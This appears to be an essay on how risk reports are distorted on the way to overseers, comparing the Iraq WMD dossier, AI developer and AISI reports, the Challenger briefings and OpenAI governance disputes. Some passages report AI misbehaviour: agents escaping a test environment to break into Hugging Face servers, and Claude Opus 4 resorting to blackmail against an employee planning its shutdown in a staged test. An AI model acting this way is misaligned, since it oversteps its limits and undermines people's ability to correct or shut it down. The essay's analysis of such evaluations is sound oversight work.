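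| Delivery of biological weapons | By bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, plus "including potentially against the US Homeland" |

Deleting the three words "we judge that" from a long document makes an opinion read as a fact. The committee concluded that the agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public" by removing such caveats. It also objected to the added phrase about the US homeland, which conveyed a level of threat inconsistent with the classified text.

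The white paper's claim that all the experts agreed Saddam was seeking nuclear weapons is harder to fault. The State Department's bureau did think he wanted them and was making at least a limited effort to get them, so the claim is defensible if "seeking" means only that. But the bureau's main point was that the evidence did not show a comprehensive program to build a bomb. The white paper concealed this disagreement, which the original had spelled out.

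The white paper did mention one dispute. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, and most of the agencies thought they were for machines that enrich uranium. The white paper noted that "some" specialists, whom it did not name, believed the tubes were probably for conventional weapons. The classified estimate identified the Department of Energy, which employed the government's leading experts on enrichment, among the doubters. Readers of the public version could see that the doubters were a minority, but not that they included those experts.

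Members of Congress were allowed to read the classified estimate, but *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past its five-page summary. Access to the original helps an overseer only if someone compares the later version with it.

### When the original is wrong

Comparing versions shows only what changed after the first one, so it can't reveal that the first version was wrong. One source in the Iraq case is an example.

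An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his reports to Washington. Only one American official met him before the war, and that official came away with doubts. The classified estimate nevertheless stated that "Baghdad has mobile facilities" for producing biological agents, and Secretary of State Colin Powell described them to the UN Security Council in February 2003. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on the laboratories had come from Curveball, and that he was a fabricator. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

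Powell's claim about the laboratories largely matched the estimate, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. A reader would have had to ask how many independent people had seen a laboratory and who had questioned them. An overseer can ask similar questions about AI. Five documents may agree about a model's hacking ability because they all rely on a single test by its developer.

The JIC's assessments had a similar weakness. Butler's committee found that those on chemical and biological weapons "tended to be over cautious and in some areas worst case". MI6 had no agents with firsthand knowledge of the programs, so most of its reports were inferences. When the evidence was ambiguous, the JIC tended to infer that banned programs existed and gave too little attention to other explanations. So even a dossier that had copied every JIC warning would have overstated the threat, though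 less badly.

Intelligence agencies had made the opposite mistake a decade earlier. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear program was much further along than Western governments had believed. An overseer should therefore mark wording that makes a danger sound smaller as carefully as wording that makes it sound larger.

### A company report in two versions

AI developers also write private and public versions of the same report, and in one recent case the public version was more reassuring. Anthropic stated in its public report of August 2026 that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That figure matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling.

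*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which Anthropic let METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

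| | Private version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Probably below two, but plausibly above | Below two |
| Scope | Central estimate just under two | No figure, only "not yet" |

Both versions put the best estimate below two, so the public one was not false. But a director who read only that version would have believed that the company was safely below the threshold, when its own staff thought the company might already have passed it. Anthropic's public wording left out doubts, as the British dossier had, but the effect was to understate a possible danger rather than overstate one.

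### The letter to Prime Minister Burnham

On November 29, 2026, Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute (AISI), and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next afternoon, Burnham discussed the letter with the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

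The letter deals partly with recursive self-improvement. In the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which came out on the day of the hearing, the term means the full automation of AI research, so that AI systems develop their successors and no human needs to intervene. AI companies already give much of this work to their models, but people still set the priorities and judge the results.

*Burnham* (Self, 2026), an article on the news site Politics.co.uk, quotes the letter's central warning. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that if things continue "on the current course", AI "could advance faster" than people's ability to supervise and control it. They wrote that they "believe" this but are "highly uncertain", and described the consequences for harm as "potentially significant".

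Burnham kept that caveat when he read the sentence to the MPs, including the words "highly uncertain", according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Associated Press paraphrased the same words in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which says the institute believes this "though is not certain". That is a much weaker caveat, because someone who is 95% sure of something is not certain of it, but is not highly uncertain either.

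The wording about recursive self-improvement changed more. The press release from Burnham's office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), contains both a summary of his remarks and a statement in his name.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| AISI's letter, November 29 | The prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" |
| Downing Street's summary, November 30 | "It looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves few people or none |
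| Burnham's statement in the same release | "The world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" |
| Burnham speaking to MPs | "We're at the tipping point where it could tip into" a harmful technology |
| Headline on the Associated Press story | The world "is at an AI tipping point" |

Downing Street's summary is cautious, using "looks like" and "could be" to show that this may not happen. Burnham's statement, a few paragraphs further down, omits both phrases and adds the word "dangerous". The press release does not include the phrase "highly uncertain". When he spoke to the MPs, Burnham moved from approaching the tipping point to being at it, although he still said only that the technology "could" tip into harm. The headline writer kept the tipping point and dropped "could".

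The source of the claim changed too. De Zoete and Burnikell gave the institute's view, but the summary attributes the claim to Burnham's conversations with the institute and with the leaders of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and may have heard something that justified firmer language. A legislator could ask him whether he did. The phrase "tipping point" doesn't appear in the lines that Reuters, the Associated Press or Politics.co.uk quoted from the letter, so it is safer to attribute it to Burnham than to the institute.

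#### How the headlines differed

Some headlines stayed close to the letter. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) kept "could" and attributed the warning to Burnham. It left out the institute's uncertainty and the condition "on the current course", but a headline has little room for either.

*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), on the technology site IT Pro, changed the scope of the claim. The headline is about how AI operates, whereas recursive self-improvement concerns how developers build it. A company could in principle automate all of its AI research and still be able to switch the resulting model off. Burnham's own statement had already begun this change by referring to systems that could build themselves "without human control", whereas AISI's primer refers to no human intervention. Woollacott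 also describes the letter as research. The letter cites research, including the doubling times for cyber tasks covered in the previous section, but its central warning is a judgment by two officials.

The largest change came in a summary of the Reuters story. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026) said the institute had found that recursive self-improvement "has sped up sharply in recent months". The letter had described it as something that hadn't started but had come closer. The site defines the term as AI systems helping to improve themselves, which is much looser than the institute's definition. By that definition the sentence is roughly right, since de Zoete and Burnikell saw evidence that companies' use of AI to build new models was accelerating development. But anyone who knows the usual meaning would conclude that AI was already developing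 itself without people. An overseer should check whether a technical term has kept its definition from one version to the next, and treat a new definition as a change in scope.

#### What made the warning sound weaker

All of these changes made the warning stronger or more immediate, but some omissions made it weaker. Downing Street's press release omits De Zoete and Burnikell's statement that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It also omits their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

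A minister who hears only that AI is approaching a tipping point might reasonably wait for proof that it has arrived. According to the letter, that proof might come too late to help, which affects how an overseer should interpret a lack of evidence. Self quoted the passage in full, so anyone who read past the headline could find it.

The institute's primer describes the pace of automation as uncertain and says there are reasons why progress "could slow down as well as speed up". The press release omits this caveat too, and says frontier models are advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Downing Street gave no source for that claim.

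### How far the comparison with Iraq goes

In both cases, specialists gave a prime minister a judgment and said how unsure they were, but the government's main public document presented the judgment without the doubt. Each document also had a catchy phrase, and "45 minutes" and "tipping point" spread much more widely than any warning about the evidence.

Burnham handled the uncertainty better than Blair did. Blair wrote that the intelligence had put the matter beyond doubt, which contradicted the JIC's description of it, while Burnham told Parliament that his experts were highly uncertain. Burnham also deserves credit for asking for the AI Security Institute letter to be published, since publication lets anyone check his wording against his advisers'. The government put the letter online about ten minutes after the press release, and journalists were quoting it directly by the end of the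 afternoon. In Blair's case, the British public waited almost two years, until Butler reported, to see how the JIC had qualified its assessments.

The claims themselves differ in kind. The judgments that Iraq had chemical weapons in 2002 were about conditions at the time, so inspectors could eventually check them, and they proved wrong. The institute's warning is about what could happen if things continue as they are, and it gives no date or probability. It remains unresolved and may be hard to resolve at all. If AI stays under control for the next few years, the warning may have been mistaken, or it may have persuaded governments and companies to change course.

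The outcome wouldn't settle whether the retelling was faithful, either. If the search teams had found chemical weapons in Iraq, "beyond doubt" would still have been a false description of what the JIC knew in September 2002. If AI does outrun human oversight, the institute will still have been highly uncertain in November 2026, and the press release will still have omitted this. An overseer can therefore compare the versions on the day a report arrives, without waiting to learn who was right. Anyone who wants to pass on this warning can use the institute's own sentence, which is 30 words including the caveat.

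## Learn why reports change on the way up

An overseer who compares versions of a report can see what changed but not why, and knowing why helps predict which way the next report will be wrong. Some changes come from ordinary summarizing and would happen even if everyone in the reporting chain were honest and had nothing to gain. Others happen because somebody wants the overseer to believe or do something. The two kinds can look identical on the page, so an overseer who finds a missing caveat shouldn't assume that anyone meant to hide it.

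### Conclusions travel and the evidence stays behind

James March and Herbert Simon, who studied how large organizations make decisions, described the most basic reason reports change in *Organizations* (1958) and called it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence, then passes on only the conclusion. The next person usually can't check it and can only decide whether to trust the sender.

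Doubts add up as a report moves up the chain, but uncertainty absorption hides them. Suppose testers are 80% sure their hacking exercises brought out everything a model can do, a manager is 80% sure the exercises are a fair guide to real attacks, and a briefer is 80% sure the model's safeguards will hold. Each passes on a plain "yes", so the overseer hears that the model is not a serious risk. If the three judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

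March and Simon did not think organizations could avoid this, since nobody could run one if everyone passed on raw data. They added that people who absorb uncertainty gain influence, because everyone after them works from their version. They also expected uncertainty to be absorbed closer to the source when the data are complex and the organization lacks good terms for describing them. AI testing fits that description, since few people can interpret the logs of a model's hacking attempts. Those few may make the most important judgments long before a director sees a draft.

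Uncertainty absorption can make a false reassurance seem more certain as easily as a false alarm. Doubts that would have made a threat look less certain disappeared from Britain's Iraq dossier, while Anthropic's public report in August 2026 left out doubts that would have made a threat look more likely.

### Users can be surer than makers

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a related pattern in the history of American nuclear missiles. The engineers who calculated how accurately a missile would land knew how much judgment went into the figure, since nobody had ever fired one along its wartime route. Officials who were committed to the missile program but not involved in this work were much more certain of the figure. But people who distrusted the program, or preferred bombers, had strong doubts. If uncertainty is plotted against distance from the work,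 it dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

Many of the people who brief overseers about AI are probably in that dip. A product manager or the head of a government AI program knows the technology well and depends on it, but did not run the tests. They tend to be too sure that a system does what its supporters believe. They may overstate how well a model works, or understate a danger because everyone trusts the safeguard.

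MacKenzie's curve illustrates what he learned from documents and interviews, not measurements of anyone's certainty. The makers are not always the most doubtful. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen reported that some American climate modelers were so attached to their models that they were slower to see the weaknesses than other scientists who worked nearby. An overseer who goes back to the testers will often, but not always, hear more doubt than the briefer conveyed.

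### What happens to a message in a chain of people

Psychologists have studied retelling with experiments like the children's game of telephone. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment with chains of ten people. The first person read about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial chemical, then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. Along the way, the messages became shorter and less accurate, and they differed more between chains.

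Opinions about how dangerous triclosan was survived the retelling better than the facts did. People shaped the message to fit what they already thought, which influenced the next person's judgment. In the researchers' computer simulation of this process, small leanings tended to become more extreme, even if the original message contradicted them. Retelling therefore tends to move a report toward what the people in the chain already believe. Officials who think AI is mostly hype may weaken a warning, while those already alarmed may strengthen it.

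Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills found a more consistent direction of change in *Bad News Has Wings* (2018). They gave the first person in each chain of eight a balanced text about either nuclear power, which many people dread, or food additives, which they fear less. Each person wrote a message for the next. Messages contained more negative statements further along the chain, especially when they were about nuclear power. In some chains, a person near the end also read the original text, but this did not remove the bias. Knowing something about the subject reduced it.

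Other experiments point the other way. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, networked players could send one another "safe" or "danger" signals when a simulated disaster might be coming. Safe signals spread significantly faster than danger signals, even when the safe signals were false and the warnings true. In a related experiment with several rounds, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safe signals reached more people than true warnings in the first round when a disaster was coming, but true warnings reached more people in later rounds.

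The experiments may disagree because Jagiello and Hills's participants wrote about a frightening subject with no immediate decision to make, whereas the players had to react to an uncertain threat. Both results fit the social amplification of risk model, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* summarizes the model, in which people and organizations act as "amplification stations" that can heighten or weaken the sense of risk. None of the experiments tested professionals who had the original report in front of them. An official who can look up the wording should do better than the participants did, but a minister listening to a spoken briefing between meetings is in much the same position as they were.

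Professionals do change findings, though. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), by Petroc Sumner and colleagues, compared 462 press releases about health research from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. It counted a claim as exaggerated if the claim went further than the journal article.

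| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Saying that one thing causes another | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was thus already in the universities' press releases, which scientists usually help to write and approve. The figures don't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated stories, since a scientist might have made the same claim to a reporter. They also don't show how much the scientific articles overstated, because the press releases and stories were judged against them. But an overseer still has good reason to check the first summary a developer or laboratory writes before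 blaming the newspapers. Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage, so press offices that exaggerated to attract attention may have gained nothing.

### Why reports grow vague when interests differ

A university wants its research noticed, and most people in an AI reporting chain also have interests of their own. Economists have worked out what information can still get through when the person reporting has different interests from the person deciding. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studied what economists now call cheap talk, which means statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't check.

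Suppose an adviser knows exactly how capable a model is on a scale from 0 to 100. The overseer knows only that every value is equally likely, and wants to act on the true one. The adviser wants the overseer to act as if the model were 10 points more capable than it is. If the overseer believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each. The overseer would expect this and subtract 10, so the adviser would add more, and soon the overseer would learn nothing from exact figures.

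A vague report can stay truthful even when the adviser wants the overseer to act on a number higher than the true one. Suppose the adviser may say only "low", for anything below 30, or "high", for anything above. The overseer assumes the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the true value is 20, the adviser wants the overseer to act on 30, and truthfully says "low" because 15 is much closer to 30 than 65 is. At exactly 30 the adviser wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so neither report serves the adviser better.

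The same calculation gives the most precise report that an adviser would have reason to make truthfully at other levels of disagreement.

| How many points higher the adviser wants the overseer to go | Most precise report possible |
|---|---|
| 2 | Five ranges: 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 5 | Three ranges: 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 |
| 10 | Two ranges: 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 or more | Nothing useful |

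The ranges are narrowest at the end of the scale the adviser would rather avoid. An adviser who wants a model to seem powerful reveals a lot about its ability by calling it weak, but very little by calling it strong. The pattern in the table is reversed for an adviser who wants the model to seem weak.

The overseer in this example loses detail but is not fooled on average. This assumes that the overseer knows which way the adviser leans and how far, that the two deal with each other only once, and that the adviser loses nothing by lying. An overseer who doesn't know about the adviser's interest can be misled outright. An adviser who expects somebody to check the claim later, or who needs to be believed next year, has reason to be more precise than the table allows. People may also be more honest than the theory implies. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang had volunteers play this kind of game for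 *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006). Messages became less informative as interests diverged, but senders told the truth more often than the theory predicts for people who care only about their own winnings.

The EU code lets a developer describe a risk as "moderate", and this theory offers one reason to do so. Another is that the developer may not know the figure. An overseer can ask for the figure and the evidence behind it, which makes the claim checkable.

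### When silence is informative

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom analyzed reports that can be checked. Suppose ten developers have their safeguards tested and receive different scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the best. They can withhold their scores but can't falsify them. The developer with a 10 publishes it. Overseers can then conclude that the rest scored 9 or less, with an average of 5, so the developer with a 9 also gains by publishing. The same reasoning then applies to the developer with an 8, and so on, until only the worst is silent and silence is as bad as publishing a 1.

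This works only if overseers know that the result exists, know which result the company would like them to see, and assume the worst when the company is silent. Publishing must also place little burden on the company. If some of the ten developers might never have run the test, a developer that scored 2 can stay silent and let people assume it never ran the test either.

Overseers of AI often don't know which tests a company ran, and companies have good reasons for withholding results. A detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could itself be dangerous, and some findings would help competitors. Overseers would therefore often be wrong to treat an omission as an admission of guilt. It would be more useful for them to ask for a complete list of the tests a company has run, including those whose results it won't share. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence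 similarly let readers know there was evidence they had not seen.

People tend to be too trusting when others say nothing. In an experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), participants who held a number could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. They mostly revealed favorable numbers and withheld poor ones. The receivers did not allow for this enough, so they guessed that withheld numbers were higher than they were.

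### What another intermediary does

Most overseers hear from somebody who heard from somebody else. *Hierarchical cheap talk*, by Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada (2013), extends the cheap-talk theory to such chains. As long as nobody in the chain chooses messages at random, adding an intermediary can never increase the information that gets through, and may reduce it. The order of the intermediaries makes no difference, so putting the most impartial person next to the overseer doesn't make up for a biased one earlier in the chain.

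In the example above, an adviser who leans by only 2 points can tell the overseer which of five ranges a model falls into. If the adviser must report through an official who leans by 10, the overseer can learn at most which of three ranges the model falls into: 0 to 25, 25 to 59 or 59 to 100. That is worse than hearing from the adviser directly, but better than hearing from an adviser who leans by 10 and knows the exact figure. The official knows only the range and so has less room to slant the report.

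Ambrus and colleagues also found exceptions. If an intermediary sometimes scrambles the message unpredictably, the original source may gain less by exaggerating and so may be willing to say more, but this isn't a practical basis for a briefing process. A more important limit is that their analysis assumes intermediaries know only what they have been told. A scientist at the AI Security Institute who has tested the model can correct a developer's claim in a way that an official who has only read it can't.

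### Developers control much of the evidence

Developers decide which tests to run and who sees the results. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall looked at how tobacco, drug and chemical companies handled evidence about their products, and sorted the practices that could hide AI risks into four types. The examples here are invented.

| What the company controls | How it could affect an AI report |
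|---|---|
| Which research gets done | A developer never tests whether its model helps novices make a weapon |
| Who sees the results | Executives get the worrying result, but the board doesn't |
| How credible the evidence seems | A developer dismisses an outside test as unrealistic without repeating it |
| Whether the company admits the risk | Staff discuss a danger aloud but avoid writing it down |

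Ezell and Bucknall argue that AI companies may have incentives to do such things. Companies in other industries have done them, which makes the concern reasonable but doesn't show how common such practices are in AI.

The law can strengthen a company's incentive to withhold information about dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies have a "perverse incentive" to suppress documentation of dangers if they aren't required to produce it and let others examine it. A company that discloses a danger before it has a fix also risks lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal protection for companies that report early, because companies may otherwise have strong reasons to keep quiet.

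Those incentives push toward understating danger. Customers and investors pay for capable models, which gives companies an incentive to overstate ability. The same company may therefore want its model to sound more capable in a prospectus than in a safety assessment. An overseer can compare what a developer tells each audience, as Zinner did with Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

A company can also underestimate a risk even when nobody is trying to hide it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, lists incentives, hubris, limited imagination and the splitting of knowledge among teams as causes. If one team knows that a model can find software flaws and another knows that it can reach the internet, both may truthfully report that their part is safe.

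### Evaluators need the companies' goodwill

Outside evaluators are supposed to correct for a developer's interests, but they usually need the developer's permission to test a model before release. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. An evaluator who expects to need access again has a reason to soften a criticism or drop a demand.

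Evaluators' dependence on companies also affects the tests. Some evaluators told Axios that companies now gave them days with a new model instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Chan says these problems arise partly because companies grant access voluntarily. These problems keep the tests from bringing out everything a model can do, so even a frank evaluator may understate its abilities.

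Outsiders can't easily tell how often evaluators hold back. METR has published criticism of companies that give it access, and has told readers when Anthropic redacted its evidence. That is a good sign about METR, but weak evidence about evaluators with fewer other sources of income or a smaller reputation. An overseer can ask an evaluator how long the testing lasted, what the company refused, and whether the company could veto any part of the report.

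### Advocates and rivals want claims of a certain size

Some people outside the companies want a finding to be alarming, and others want it to be trivial. A test that Anthropic described in May 2025 appealed to both groups. Researchers gave AI models access to a fictional company's emails. A model could learn from them that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. A news outlet soon ran a headline saying that an AI system "resorts to blackmail", and the finding came up in Congress.

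Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts how most of the coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that the team kept closing off the model's other options until the harmful one looked best. He wanted to teach people about the risk with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". The result shows that the model could resort to blackmail under those conditions, but it gives an overseer very little evidence of how often that would happen in an office.

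In July 2025 the AI Security Institute criticized studies of this kind, saying that people often interpreted them "in exaggerated or unwarranted ways". David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, then used the criticism to argue that the tests rested on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". He left out the institute's statements that its criticisms did not apply to every study and that it wanted better research because it took the risks seriously. Many of the alarming headlines had similarly left out the conditions of Anthropic's test.

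An overseer should therefore apply the same questions to a debunking as to a warning. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the team had stated the conditions at the start of its own account and should not take all the blame for how others interpreted it. That is partly fair, but anyone who designs a demonstration to shock people can expect some of them to repeat only the shocking part.

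### Overseers reward simple answers

Overseers also change the reports they get. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski described analysts who give officials a single firm prediction that their evidence can't support. He retold a story in which an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range for a forecast and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski argued that analysts respond to incentives, and that the public and policymakers often reward strong conclusions.

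*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) analyzes another version of the problem. A manager who can't observe the quality of an employee's work may judge it by whether it matches the manager's own opinion. The employee then has a reason to guess that opinion and report something close to it, even if the manager wants the truth. This matters less if the manager can check the work independently, which overseers of AI usually can't do.

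As reports move up, they tend to become more certain and closer to what the overseer already thinks. Ministers may hear fewer warnings if they have called AI the key to economic growth, or fewer reasons for doubt if they have called it an emergency. Overseers can change this more easily than they can change a company's incentives, for example by asking for the range of views before giving their own.

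### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An event at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 raised the question of what happens to people who give outsiders information about their company. In July, OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact.

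About a month after METR's report, OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI spoke of a pattern of misconduct and several violations but did not publish the specifics. In a further statement on October 9, the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

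The day before, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking information to the press and said they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs by talking to outsiders.

| Researcher | The researcher's account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him in person that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job |
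| Wang | She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | He was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, with the knowledge of senior leaders, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

Balesni added on social media that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI disputes that. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the findings of the company's investigation, and the researchers might have breached policy even if their explanations are accurate.

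The effect on later reports depends only partly on who is right. According to Korbak and colleagues, staff had become afraid to speak, and "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The researchers have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a measure of how staff behavior changed. Employees who are unsure of the rules may tell an evaluator less than the rules allow, which would make dangers harder to find. But enforcing confidentiality could also make deep access easier to sustain, because a company will show outsiders its most sensitive evidence only if it trusts its staff and the outsiders to protect it. This argument is much stronger if the company tells its employees exactly what they may share.

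### What OpenAI's board was not told

Information may fail to reach an overseer because senior executives never passed it on. Helen Toner was a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner resigned. In a podcast interview the following May, she accused him of years of withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying to the board. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024).

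Her other examples matter more to anyone who oversees safety. Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. He had also not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner said he had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" each time, and that the directors took years to conclude they could not rely on him.

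Others gave similar evidence in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Shivon Zilis, also a former director, said the board was extremely concerned about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Asked whether he was telling the truth, Murati said no.

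Several of these witnesses had reasons to be critical of Altman. Toner and McCauley had lost a fight with him, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with Musk. The jury rejected Musk's suit, but the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its charitable origins, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors' accounts were accurate. An earlier review by the law firm WilmerHale found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the board. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. That describes why the directors acted, and they could still have received poor information about safety.

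Executives may also have had an innocent reason for not telling OpenAI's board about the ChatGPT launch. Staff had reportedly thought of it as a "low-key research preview", and software developers had been able to use the underlying model for months. An executive who honestly considered the launch minor might not have mentioned it, which would be uncertainty absorption rather than concealment. Either way, the directors could learn nothing from the silence, because they didn't know there was a launch to ask about.

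## Question a technical briefing

A briefing lets an overseer ask questions before deciding, but it can also hide a lot. After the United States lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, investigators reconstructed the briefings before each disaster in detail, sometimes hour by hour. Both times, engineers had doubts that senior managers either never heard about or heard only as reassurance.

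### Challenger: the objection that stopped halfway

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). No shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C).

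The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, took testimony about the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, told NASA in a conference call not to launch below 53°F, because the flight at that temperature had left the worst soot they had seen behind a seal. One participant pointed out that another shuttle had leaked soot at 75°F, so cold might not be the cause. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, couldn't put numbers on his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

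Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the objections of Boisjoly and a colleague. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

| Who | What they knew by launch time |
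|---|---|
| The 34 people on the call | Thiokol had advised against launching, then changed its advice |
| William Lucas, director of the NASA center in charge of the boosters | Some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold, but everyone now agreed to launch |
| Arnold Aldrich, shuttle program manager | The ships that recovered used boosters were in bad weather. Nobody mentioned the seals |
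| Jesse Moore, head of space flight, and Gene Thomas, launch director | Nothing about the objection |

Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision makers would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, spoke to Aldrich that night about the ships but not the seals. He argued that the seals were a matter for his own level and had been resolved there, like many problems that never reached Aldrich. He had a point, because nobody at the top of a large program can hear every technical argument. But Thiokol had advised against a launch and then reversed itself within an hour without running a new test. A senior official would want to know that even if the reversal was right.

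### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew on a flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

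Feynman also collected estimates of how likely the main engines were to cause a mission to fail.

| Source | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers | 1 in 300 |
| The manufacturer's engineers | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers at NASA reported to the managers whose figure was over 300 times lower. But the engineers also disagreed with each other, and the manufacturer's were much more optimistic than NASA's. An overseer who asks to hear from "the engineers" should therefore ask which engineers they will hear from and who employs them.

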